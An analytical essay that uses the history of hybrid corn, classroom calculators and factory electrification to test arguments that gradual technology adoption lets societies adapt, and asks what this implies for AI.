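# Gradual Introduction of Calculators and Computers, and What It Implies for the Adoption of AI

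## The argument from gradual introduction

Calculators and computers entered schools, offices and homes over several decades, and people often draw on that history when they argue about artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that these earlier tools spread slowly, that people complained and then adapted, and that the same will happen with AI. Others argue that adaptation depended on the slow pace, and that AI is arriving too fast, or is too different in kind, for anyone to count on adapting again.

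Both positions predate today's AI. Around 1960, newspapers covered an exchange between the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared thoughtless use of automatic machines, and the computer maker IBM, which urged calm. The Strategy Unit's *We've Been Here Before* (2026) retells the episode and describes today's debate as the same one with different participants.

The economist Amar Bhide (2024) argues that steam engines, computers, the internet and mRNA vaccines all developed over a long time, through the work of a great many people who had to find and overcome unforeseen problems. He says that experts who rank AI with nuclear annihilation leave this out. Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future* makes a narrower case for reassurance. For centuries, "computers" were people who worked out navigational tables and ledgers with pen and paper. Digital machines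 took over the calculating, but mathematicians did not become obsolete.

Some arguments that pass for this one do not depend on how gradually the tools were introduced. The philosopher Stephen Hicks collects old complaints about calculators and personal computers and asks whether, in hindsight, such things made anyone more stupid. Steven Sinofsky, in Hardcore Software's *From Typewriters to Transformers*, grants that users of each new tool lose some of the older skills but replies that they can do far more than their predecessors. Both argue from past false alarms, and if their arguments work, they work whether the tools took two years to spread or forty. A column in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay does address pace, and recommends for AI the treatment that calculators eventually got, "only faster, because the stakes are higher". But if people now have to adapt faster than they did to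 calculators, the calculator's history cannot show that they will manage it.

In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) argue that the standard models of how technologies spread do not fit AI, because AI is useful for almost everything, improves quickly and contributes to its own improvement. They cite a study of staff and students at one American institution of higher education, where adoption ran 2.34 times faster than the classical benchmark. A single institution is weak evidence, and they are worried about a cycle of boom and bust in investment, not about danger from the systems. Still, if they are right about the models, the adoption curves of earlier technologies are a poor guide to how AI will spread.

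Written out as premises, the reassuring argument needs four claims:

1. Calculators, computers and similar tools did spread slowly.
2. The slowness is what allowed the public to learn how to handle them.
3. AI is spreading at a similar pace.
4. Learning of that kind is enough for the risks of advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled humans.

Those who make the warning argument also assume that earlier tools spread slowly and that people learned to handle them as a result. They disagree with the reassuring argument only about AI, holding either that it is spreading faster or that what people learn from ordinary use will not protect them from systems more capable than they are. Both arguments therefore depend on the claim that schools and offices adapted to computers because the machines came slowly. That may be true, but they may instead have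 adapted because computers got cheap, legislators acted, or the harms were small to begin with. In that case, we could conclude much less from the pace of AI adoption than either side supposes.

### Terms, with hybrid corn as the example

The terms are easiest to define using a case that is finished and well recorded. One is the spread of hybrid corn, then a new kind of seed, across the United States, which Zvi Griliches (1957) traced state by state in *Hybrid Corn*.

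Invention is the development of a new technical method or capability. Hybrid corn was invented in two steps. In 1908 the breeder G. H. Shull suggested raising yields by crossing inbred lines, but the resulting seed was expensive and the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones, at Connecticut's agricultural experiment station, proposed crossing two of these hybrids, which made the seed practical to produce. Deployment means making a product available, whether or not anyone uses it. Small amounts of hybrid seed went on sale in Connecticut in 1920 and in Iowa in 1924, and from 1933 experiment stations distributed it to farmers in commercial quantities.

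Adoption is the decision of a person, firm or institution to use a technology, such as a farmer's decision to plant hybrid corn. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and deepens, including the changes it brings to work, rules and institutions. In Iowa, the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940, and over the same years the number of producers with entries in one district of the state's yield test rose from 5 to 45. Public learning covers what users, institutions and lawmakers find out from using a technology, and the skills, norms and laws they build on it. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that farmers doubted the new corn at first, and almost none of them planted all their land with it on the first try. They ran a small trial and looked at the harvest, while the state's yield tests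 showed publicly how the seed performed.

Whether hybrid corn was a slow technology depends on which period is counted. It took ten years to get from the idea to a workable method and about fifteen more before farmers could buy the seed in quantity, but Iowa then switched to it in about five years.

How gradual adoption looks also depends on the area measured. A corn hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat much of the work for each region, and good hybrids reached the South only in the mid-1940s. Griliches cautions against blaming southern farmers for the delay, since for years they had nothing suitable to plant. The national curve looks gradual partly because it combines quick local changes that began at different dates.

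### The S-curve

Plotted against time, the share of acreage under hybrid seed rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. This is the S-curve, and its usual mathematical form is the logistic function:

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

K is the ceiling, the level at which the share settles. The midpoint t0 is the date when the share is half of K, and r sets the steepness. Growth is proportional both to the share already reached and to the gap remaining between that share and K, so the curve is flat at either end. Griliches used this function to reduce each state's history to three numbers (an origin, a slope and a ceiling) and then looked for the causes of each.

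The formula gives the time a technology takes to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, K. The share is 0.1K when 1 + e^(-r(t - t0)) equals 10, so the exponential term is 9 and t = t0 - ln(9)/r. The share is 0.9K when the exponential term is 1/9, so t = t0 + ln(9)/r. The climb therefore takes 2 ln(9)/r, or about 4.39/r years. A technology that takes 20 years has an r of about 0.22, and one that takes 4 years has an r of about 1.1. Griliches estimated r at 1.02 for Iowa and 0.51 for Alabama, which gives 4.3 and 8.6 years.

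For anyone who has to adapt, the important difference is how much time they have before the midpoint. Suppose a school board or a legislature first pays attention when a technology reaches a tenth of its final level. It then has ten years until the midpoint if r = 0.22, but only two if r = 1.1. If both technologies will eventually reach universal use, then five years before the midpoint the slow one already has 25 per cent of its possible users, while the fast one has 0.4 per cent, which is few enough to overlook.

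The logistic curve is much better at describing a finished transition than at forecasting one in progress. Griliches found the ceiling, K, by plotting his data on special graph paper and trying values until the points fell on a straight line, and he threw out observations below 5 and above 95 per cent of the ceiling. This method doesn't work in a technology's first years, when a curve heading for 20 per cent looks nearly identical to one heading for 100. He regarded the logistic as a way to summarize data, like a slightly more sophisticated average. He later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with a formula in which time alone seems to drive adoption, and that he had also tried one driven by profitability.

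His doubt matters for the claim that slowness caused the learning, because different mechanisms produce the same S-shaped curve. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, sorts the explanations into two broad groups. In the first, adopters respond to each other. The best known of these are epidemic models, in which people hear from earlier users, their uncertainty falls, and use spreads like an infection. In the second, potential adopters differ in size, skills or resources, and these differences determine who adopts when. An epidemic curve reflects learning, but a curve of the second kind can arise without it, for instance if a falling price brings in one group after another.

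The small trial plots of hybrid corn suggest that farmers were learning, but the speed of adoption varied between regions mainly with profit, which was highest where yields were high and farms grew many acres of corn. Griliches connects the two by arguing that, under uncertainty, people notice a large difference sooner than a small one. Iowa's farmers switched faster than Alabama's, yet there is no sign that they learned less, and if anything the benefit was easier to see in Iowa. This counts against any simple rule that slower adoption means more learning. The evidence is limited, though, because a corn yield is visible within one season, while a technology's harms may take many years to appear.

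### From Iowa to a general theory

Sociologists had studied the new corn seed before Griliches did. Bryce Ryan and his student Neal Gross interviewed Iowa farmers about it in Jefferson and Grand Junction, which, according to *The Diffusion Paradigm*, are within thirty miles of the farm where Everett Rogers grew up. Rogers went on to synthesise the research on diffusion. When he published the first edition of his textbook in 1962, he could draw on 405 publications about the subject. In the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) counted 3,085.

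Rogers treats diffusion as a kind of communication that travels through particular channels, over time, among the members of a social system. People are uncertain whether a new idea will work better than the old practice, so they look for information and get much of it from near-peers who have already tried the idea. Because learning is part of the theory, Rogers can fairly be called a precursor of the reassuring argument.

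In this account, however, people mostly learn whether to adopt. Rogers himself complained that researchers had concentrated on the decision to adopt an innovation and neglected its implementation and consequences, and he gave a section of the book to the field's "pro-innovation bias". The theory was developed largely to explain why good things such as better seed and clean water catch on slowly, so it is less useful for explaining how a society discovers that a popular product is doing damage, or how it then responds.

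### How long technologies have taken to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) is the standard reference for the longer record, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. In the working version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), the average is 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so the lags varied widely. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

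Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention. In the 2008 version, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average. An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn had found a marked acceleration after the Second World War, but in this version the lag shortens at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before the digital era. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. Their estimates range from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks, with 51 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet. They also find a much steeper decline for technologies invented after 1990. This result is weaker than it looks because it rests on three generations of mobile network, and the data for these count people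 living within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

These figures support the first premise only in part. Comin and Hobijn define the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. They infer the adoption date from the curvature of later output figures, and they had to set aside nearly a third of their country-technology pairs because the inferred date fell more than ten years before the invention. More importantly, a long lag is mostly a period in which people in the country do not have the technology, so they may hear about it but cannot learn by using it. The reassuring argument depends on how long use takes to build up after adoption, which the lag does not measure. And if each generation of technology tends to arrive sooner than the last, we cannot assume that people will have as much time with AI as they had with earlier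 tools.

### Four things that can be gradual

"Gradual" can describe a technology's capability, people's access to it, the number who use it, or the depth of their use. With hybrid corn, these did not change together. The hybrids yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than the old varieties, and breeders kept replacing them with better ones (capability). Farmers in the South could buy good seed about a decade after farmers in Iowa (access). A farmer with one trial plot counted as a user but added little to the hybrid acreage, which reflects both the number of users and the depth of their use.

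Economists call the number of users the extensive margin and the depth of use the intensive margin. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that technologies no longer follow a logistic S-curve when the measure includes depth of use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) therefore estimates both when each technology arrived in each country and how intensively people then used it. Arrival and intensity need not move together. Fink and colleagues report that arrival lags between rich and poor countries have narrowed, but that developing economies still use the average technology at only 53 per cent of the intensity of advanced ones, and personal computers at about half.

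The evidence on AI separates in the same way. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he assigns a different measure to each stage: benchmarks (standard tests) for methods, uplift studies of how much a product helps people for applications, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later adaptation of organisations. One person can cite rapidly rising test scores and another slow productivity growth, and both can be right. Reassuring arguments tend to draw on depth of use, which does change slowly, while warnings tend to draw on capability and access. The speed of a "takeoff", the move from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, concerns only capability, although Narayanan thinks slow adoption would also hold capability back, because AI now has to learn by doing.

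The kind of gradualness that matters depends on the harm. A general decline in pupils' arithmetic would require many users and heavy use. But one person with a sufficiently capable system could do serious damage when almost no one else had tried it yet.

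## Pocket calculators in American classrooms

When pocket calculators appeared in the early 1970s, the main fear was that children's arithmetic would generally decline. Calculators spread quickly, though people who cite the episode for reassurance tend to describe a gradual arrival, some alarm and a successful adjustment. Americans bought calculators within a few years, but their schools took about two decades to work out when pupils could use them.

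### Quickly into homes, slowly into lessons

During the 1960s, Texas Instruments, Hewlett-Packard, Canon, Sharp and Busicom competed to build smaller calculators using integrated circuits, chips that combine many electronic components. Pocket models went on sale in Japan in 1970, and Hewlett-Packard released the HP-35 in 1972. The historian Everill (2025) notes in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* that early models cost hundreds of dollars, but that buyers could find one for $8 by 1976. In 1975, Science News reported that there was one calculator for every nine Americans, a figure that the education-technology site Hack Education repeats in its history of the device.

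Children soon had calculators too. Around 1980 the mathematics educator Marilyn Suydam compiled the available surveys in *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education*. In a national assessment, three-quarters of nine-year-olds owned or could use a calculator, as did 80 per cent of thirteen-year-olds and 85 per cent of seventeen-year-olds. Local figures ranged from 68 per cent of children in a Missouri study to more than 90 per cent of households in a Florida one. Suydam dated the collapse in prices to 1974 and 1975, so most of this spread happened in about five years, roughly as long as Iowa's farmers took to switch to hybrid corn. The comparison is loose, because children who could borrow a parent's calculator count as having access, and borrowing a calculator takes much less commitment than planting a field.

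In 1979 Robert Reys and colleagues interviewed a random sample of 194 teachers in ten Missouri school districts. According to Suydam, 84 per cent of them thought that children should have calculators available in school, but only 35 per cent had ever used them in a mathematics class. Use ranged from 14 per cent of primary teachers to 62 per cent of senior high school teachers.

Several years later little had changed. In 1986 few mathematics teachers in Kansas regularly taught with calculators, and none in the Lawrence school district did, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago*. In 1987 Suydam's best estimate was that between 20 and 50 per cent of elementary classes used them to some extent. Such a wide range suggests that nobody had measured their use carefully. Calculators sold for under $10 by then, so cost can hardly have been the obstacle. Suydam blamed resistance from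 parents and teachers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, she said that the same parents who insisted on computers for their schools often opposed calculators.

Schools controlled calculator use in lessons and examinations, but not in homework. Everill quotes an administrator in the Princeton school district who warned in 1976 that the danger might be in schools not dealing with the question of calculators "because the kid has them anyway".

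### The dispute from 1975 to the SAT

At first people disagreed mostly about how old pupils should be before they used calculators. In the mid-1970s the magazine *Mathematics Teacher* ran a survey in which 72 per cent of respondents, mainly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving calculators to seventh graders (aged about twelve). Scientific American's *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator* cites the figure as an example of early resistance. In 1975 the National Advisory Committee on Mathematical Education (NACOME) suggested that pupils in the eighth grade and above should have calculators for all class work and exams. Because this recommendation started one grade higher, a teacher could have agreed with both the committee and the 72 per cent, so the survey is weaker evidence of hostility to calculators than it looks.

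The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the subject's main professional body, went further in April 1980. Its *Agenda for Action* called on schools to take full advantage of calculators and computers "at all grade levels". But it also said that young children must spend a significant part of their lessons acquiring number concepts and skills without calculators, and that pupils should use them when the burden of a long computation outweighs what they learn from doing it.

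In April 1986 the council refined this policy at its annual meeting in Washington. Outside the convention hotel, John Saxon led a small group of teachers in a demonstration against it. Saxon, a retired Air Force test pilot, had become a mathematics teacher and then a textbook publisher in Oklahoma. One sign read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained" (Education Week, 1986). Saxon said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The great calculator debate* that he saw "a tremendous potential for destruction". He also had a commercial interest, because his company sold no-frills textbooks built on regular drill. Many teachers praised the books, and some credited them with large gains in test scores.

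In the same year Connecticut became the first state to require calculators on a state-mandated test, in a special section of its eighth-grade examination. The state's school board argued that calculators would let pupils tackle more complex problems. A consultant to the state told The Christian Science Monitor that he could do as much as he did only because the NCTM had advocated even more, so the council's bolder demands seem to have made a moderate step easier. In California there was talk of requiring textbook publishers to include a calculator in the book jacket.

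In 1988 the council sought support from the heads of the state school systems, asking the Council of Chief State School Officers to endorse its position that all students should be able to use calculators in class and in the related examinations. According to *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn’t Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988), the request led to the longest debate of the chiefs' annual meeting. Indiana's chief thought schools should do better at drills and memory work, and West Virginia's wanted pupils to master basic computation first. Minnesota's replied that mathematics experts and teachers supported the policy. The chiefs endorsed it after adding a clause that calculators "should not diminish the importance of gaining computational skills".

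Early in 1989 the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, urged teachers to use calculators more as part of an overhaul of mathematics teaching. Rothman (1989), in *Academy Urges Nation To ‘Wake Up’ And Revamp Mathematics Education*, still described this proposal as controversial, thirteen years after the $8 calculator. The NCTM published its *Standards* that same year and justified a new curriculum partly by claiming that employers no longer looked for "shopkeeper" arithmetic. The *Standards* had no legal force, but the Los Angeles Times later observed in *Recalculating the Standards of Math Instruction* that they pushed states to write their own versions.

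Examination boards accepted calculators at different times, and one temporarily reversed its decision. The College Board allowed them in its Advanced Placement calculus exam in 1983, banned them a year later because it thought the exam unfair to students who had none, and made them compulsory after another decade. New York permitted calculators in its Regents examinations in 1991 and required them from the following year. The College Board allowed them in the SAT, its general admission test for universities, in 1994 as part of a larger revision. Hack Education reports that 87 per cent of students brought a calculator to the test that year and 95 per cent by 1997. With so many students bringing one from the start, the Board was recognising an existing habit.

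The dispute continued in 1997, when California's Board of Education prohibited calculators on its statewide tests. At about that time, a contributor to a National Council of Teachers of Mathematics publication wrote that many people blamed weak results on a "dumbing down" of the curriculum, often naming calculators in elementary school as the main cause, and that the remedy proposed in California was to ban them in those grades. David Klein, a mathematician at California State University, Northridge, objected to allowing calculators on a test that covered simple arithmetic and that more than half of incoming freshmen failed.

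### What the opponents wanted

The best-remembered worry is the one a professor raised in the 1970s, when he or she asked what students would do when the battery ran out. *Calculator Use and Incorporation in the Mathematics Classroom* collects several other objections, which had more to do with habits: using a calculator was cheating, children would become unable to do any mathematics without one, and the device would do to mathematics what television had done to reading.

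Few of the people who held such views wanted to keep calculators out of schools altogether. In 1979, the Priorities in School Mathematics project surveyed educators, parents and school board members about calculators. About 88 per cent of the parents and board members wanted schools to postpone calculators until pupils had learned to calculate on paper, as did 67 per cent of the educators. Most parents and board members (89 per cent) approved of checking answers with a calculator, but only 37 per cent approved of using one for homework and 22 per cent for tests. Among educators, support was 66 per cent for homework and 50 per cent for tests.

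Another survey in Suydam's review shows how much parents' answers depended on the question. Totsye Conner asked parents of children between kindergarten and the fifth grade about calculators as a teaching aid. Only 13 per cent favoured "unrestricted" use in elementary school, but 83 per cent favoured "regulated" use. An advocate could have described public opinion as hostile or friendly by choosing which figure to report.

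The Missouri researchers concluded that teachers needed training, leadership and materials that fitted the normal curriculum. Most of those who had never taught with a calculator could think of only two uses for it: doing sums, which they thought defeated the purpose of the lesson, and checking sums already worked on paper. Teachers who had tried it said that they covered more topics and spent more time on concepts. Everill finds that teachers also asked for training from the 1970s onwards. They wanted to know when to introduce the calculator, what pupils should be able to do beforehand, and how to justify its use to parents. A teacher in Cincinnati who liked the way calculators motivated students still advised waiting until junior high school, so that the machines did not replace learning to compute.

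Even Saxon opposed calculators less completely than his picket suggests. In 1987 he accepted them in high school and perhaps in junior high. He objected to them in elementary schools, where he wanted children to practise until the basics were second nature. He argued that a child without that practice would lack the number sense to use a calculator intelligently. This is a claim about the order in which children learn things, and researchers could test it.

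### What the studies found

Researchers had started early. By the time of Suydam's review about two-thirds of all calculator studies asked whether the device hurt achievement. The typical design was simple: one group of pupils learned some mathematics with calculators, a second group learned the same material without them, and both then took a test. To combine many such studies, a meta-analysis converts each result into an effect size:

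effect size = (mean score with calculators - mean score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores vary, so a difference expressed in standard deviations doesn't depend on how a particular test is marked. Zero means no difference between the groups. At 0.5, the average pupil in the calculator group would outscore about 69 per cent of the other group, if scores follow a bell curve.

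The standard work is Ray Hembree's 1984 dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, whose results he and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published as a journal article in 1986. Hembree took 529 effect sizes from 79 research reports covering kindergarten to the twelfth grade. Because each report supplied nearly seven effect sizes on average, and results from the same pupils are not independent, this is less evidence than 529 independent results would provide. He found that average pupils who used calculators alongside traditional instruction improved their pencil-and-paper skills, both in routine exercises and in problem solving. The exception was the fourth grade, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills. Pupils with calculators also had a better attitude to mathematics and more confidence in their ability.

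Hembree separated studies in which pupils took the final test without calculators from those in which they could use them. Parents feared that children who had learned with calculators would be helpless without them, and only a test without calculators can check this. On those tests, pupils of average ability gained, except in fourth grade, while pupils of high or low ability neither gained nor lost. When pupils could use calculators on the test, those of low and average ability did better in both computation and problem solving. Part of this improvement must come from the calculator doing the arithmetic, so it is poor evidence that the pupils had learned more.

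Later research is mostly consistent with this. *The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, reviews four meta-analyses, including Hembree and Dessart's and a 2003 analysis of 54 studies by Aimee Ellington. The average effects were small to moderate and largely positive, with no sign of a general loss of skill. Students who practised with calculators but took the examination without them showed minimal gains and no harm, while those who used calculators in both improved consistently.

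The teaching also mattered. Hembree and Dessart, and later Ellington, found considerably larger improvements where teachers followed a curriculum designed around the calculator. Using it only for drill or for checking results helped less. Voinea and colleagues conclude that the effects depended largely on how teachers and students used the device. The calculator may not account for all of the larger improvement, though, since a course designed around it may also be better in other ways.

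The evidence was thinnest for the youngest children, about whom people disagreed most. Few of Hembree's studies covered kindergarten to the second grade, and Hembree and Dessart later took the fourth-grade result as a reminder that calculators do not suit every time, place and subject. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times visited a fourth-grade class in Santa Ana where pupils planned restaurant meals on a budget of $25 and added up the bill by calculator. The school still drilled its pupils, with a weekly speed test in the basic operations.

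Slow adoption helped researchers. Most classes still worked without calculators, so comparison groups were easy to find, and more than a decade of studies had accumulated before the major exams changed. Other people were slow to accept the findings. Suydam complained around 1980 that many people ignored them, and Everill finds that the newspaper debate had changed little between 1977 and 1988. By then the issue had become partisan, with Republicans mostly favoring basic skills and Democrats favoring reform. Many historians say the debate ended with the Common Core, a set of standards that most states adopted from 2010, but Hack Education describes the questions as unresolved some forty years after calculators first entered classrooms. Teachers who never used calculators also learned little from the extra time.

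### Texas Instruments and the graphing calculator

In its revised *Standards* of 2000, the NCTM left individual teachers to decide how to fit calculators into their lessons. Many did not know how, and the devices kept changing. Texas Instruments built a business on helping teachers with this. Everill, drawing on Keith Houston's history *Empire of the Sum* (2023), explains that Hewlett-Packard and Casio had the head start in graphing calculators, which plot functions on a small screen. Texas Instruments concentrated on teachers and textbook companies instead, and worked with teachers on lesson materials and training.

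Texas Instruments learned from teachers that they did not want calculators to improve as fast as computers did. Teachers had to rewrite lessons for every new function, and they had concluded from the long debate over basic skills that pupils needed a balance between using calculators and doing the work themselves. The company introduced the TI-84 Plus in 2004, and according to Everill its technology has not changed since. The calculator's limited functions suit schools because examiners can allow it in tests without giving pupils access to the internet.

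Classroom calculators had practically stopped becoming more capable, so teachers could write a lesson around the TI-84 Plus and reuse it for years. Adapting to them was much easier than keeping up with a tool that improves every few months, even if people adopt that tool slowly.

Commercial incentives may also explain the standstill. Hack Education reports that Texas Instruments' models appear on almost every list of approved calculators, that a graphing calculator cost between $50 and $175, and that the College Board excluded phones, tablets and Desmos, a free graphing app. A company whose customers must buy an approved model has little reason to improve it or cut the price. Teachers wanted stability and the company profited from it, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the standstill.

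Texas Instruments also used the research in its marketing. Its *Learning Gains from Teaching with Graphing Calculators* advertises average gains of 14 to 50 per cent, but only for teachers who use "the techniques identified as successful", and so concedes that the device alone does not produce them. It also cites an effect size of 0.85, enough to put the average calculator user above about 80 per cent of the comparison group. That figure comes from six studies and is well above the small to moderate averages in the larger reviews.

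SAT results can mislead in a similar way. Janice Scheuneman and Wayne Camara found in 2002 that students with graphing calculators outscored those with scientific ones, while students with basic four-function calculators scored only about 20 points higher than those who used none. But students who own graphing calculators have probably taken more advanced mathematics, so the comparison cannot show that the calculators raised their scores.

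### Were the critics wrong?

The history of calculators is usually taken to show that the sceptics were wrong. Scientific American counts calculators among the many educational technologies that sceptics dismissed, and argues that they broadened mathematics teaching, which critics had expected them to ruin. Everill replies that people who draw this lesson, usually to apply it to AI, show survivorship bias because they treat the technology's success as proof that the doubts were groundless. She draws on the economist Dominique Foray's idea that a series of choices, some of them due to chance, can give one technology the advantages that later make it look like the natural winner. In her account, calculators have a permanent place in classrooms because Texas Instruments met teachers' needs during a political argument, and the outcome could have been different under slightly different conditions.

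This is a good objection to anyone who cites adoption as proof, since harmful products become popular too. It has less force against the meta-analyses, which compared pupils with and without calculators and did not have to assume that a widely adopted technology deserved its success. Everill also gives no example of a similar classroom device that failed, so it is hard to judge how close the calculator came to failing.

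A stronger reason to doubt the moral is that the critics got much of what they asked for. The NCTM set aside part of the early grades for work without calculators, the state chiefs added their clause on computational skills, and California banned calculators from its tests. Hembree's favourable result is also for calculators combined with traditional instruction. Most opponents wanted children to learn the basics first, and the good results come largely from pupils who were still learning them on paper. Those results refute the prediction that calculators would destroy children's arithmetic under all conditions, but they cannot show how children would have fared with unrestricted calculators and no drill, which is what the opponents feared most.

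## Electric motors and computers in business: why the gains took decades

Pupils gained most from calculators when teachers followed a curriculum designed around them. Businesses likewise gained little from electric motors, and later from computers, until they had made complementary changes to their skills, layouts, procedures and equipment, which took decades.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the history of electricity to explain more generally why important technologies are slow to raise productivity. He was addressing economists who could not understand why American productivity was growing so slowly amid rapid innovation in electronics. He answered that electricity had been just as slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations for lighting in 1881, yet in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric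 light, and electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

### From one motor per factory to one per machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and an engine breakdown could stop the entire factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' reports from the period to reconstruct how manufacturers moved away from this arrangement.

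Factory owners began by changing as little as possible. From the 1880s, some replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts, belts and rows of machines where they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Owners thought of electricity as a convenient way to bring power to the building, for instance from a dam upriver.

During the 1890s manufacturers started to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. With this "group drive", a manager could shut down one shop while the others kept working, and the factory typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving cut them by less than 1 per cent.

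The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Once the shafts were gone, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes, let in more light and add a department without halting the rest of the plant. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) adds that walls no longer had to support the shafting, so firms could build lighter, single-storey buildings. Devine quotes an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, who reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system.

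Even so, unit drive did not become the usual method until after the First World War. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle the peak load of its own machine. Toolmakers still built most machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for motors. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple but ran well at only one speed, which suited factories better once they had more specialised machines. Firms also needed advice, because they could not count on a gain in productivity just from installing motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation free of charge.

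Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, give the capacity of American factory equipment over time, from which we can calculate how far electrification had gone:

| Year | Electric motors as a share of factory horsepower | Share of motor capacity using purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
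| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1925 | 73% | 60% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

A logistic curve through the first and last of these shares, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, has a growth rate r of about 0.15. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 29 years, compared with 4.3 years for hybrid corn among Iowa's farmers. A farmer could change seed at the next planting, but a manufacturer had to change the factory to get the full benefit of electricity.

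David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to those existing factories. Plants built for steam or water power still worked and were not profitable to replace, so firms often just added motors to the equipment they had. In the 1920s they invested heavily in new plants, which they could design for unit drive from the start. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all inputs, grew by only 0.2 per cent a year in American manufacturing from 1909 to 1919, but by 5.3 per cent a year over the next decade. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

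### What electrification was worth to a factory

National totals cannot separate the effect of electricity from everything else that changed in the 1920s. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) therefore looks at individual factories in North Carolina, using state reports for 1905 to 1926. The main sample covers 714 cotton mills. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Damron compared the change in each mill's productivity when it electrified with the change at mills that did not electrify. This removes any lasting advantage that better-run mills had from the start. Electrification raised total factor productivity (TFP) by 9 per cent and output per worker by 10 per cent.

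Some of his other results fit David's account well. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced more per worker than mills that combined it with steam or water. Electrified mills also used more machinery and power per worker, but this explains little of their gain, so Damron infers that they rearranged their machines. But he could not observe the layouts, and his comparison of fully and partly electrified mills does not correct for lasting differences in how well they were run.

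A gain of 9 per cent is also small compared with the productivity growth of the 1920s. Electric motors' share of horsepower rose by 27 percentage points between 1919 and 1929. If every American factory that converted had gained as much as these mills, the decade's conversions would have raised average productivity by about 2.5 per cent, whereas manufacturing TFP rose by about 76 per cent. The calculation is crude because other industries may have gained more than cotton mills, and factories that already had group drive could gain again by switching to unit drive. Damron cites studies, one of them by David, in which electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing TFP.

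Even on those estimates, at least half of the surge had other causes. David and Wright themselves reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the war and the restrictive laws that followed, and real hourly wages in industry after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers for longer just as they were building the new plants. David's mechanism is sound, but the history of electrification is weaker evidence of its size than people who cite it usually assume.

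### The Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox, and the figures supported his remark. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989.

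Computers were certainly spreading. Surveys by the US Census Bureau give approximately these figures:

| Year | Households with a computer | Workers using a computer at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8% | 25% |
| 1989 | 15% | 37% |
| 1997 | 37% | 50% |
| 2001 | 56% | 54% |
| 2003 | 62% | 56% |

When Solow made his remark, roughly a third of American workers used a computer on the job, but computers provided less than 5 per cent of the services of all business equipment in 1985 and about 14 per cent in 1990, according to estimates that David cites. He compares this with the extent of factory electrification at the beginning of the twentieth century. Solow could see computers everywhere because so many people had one, but the productivity figures depended on how much work people did with them.

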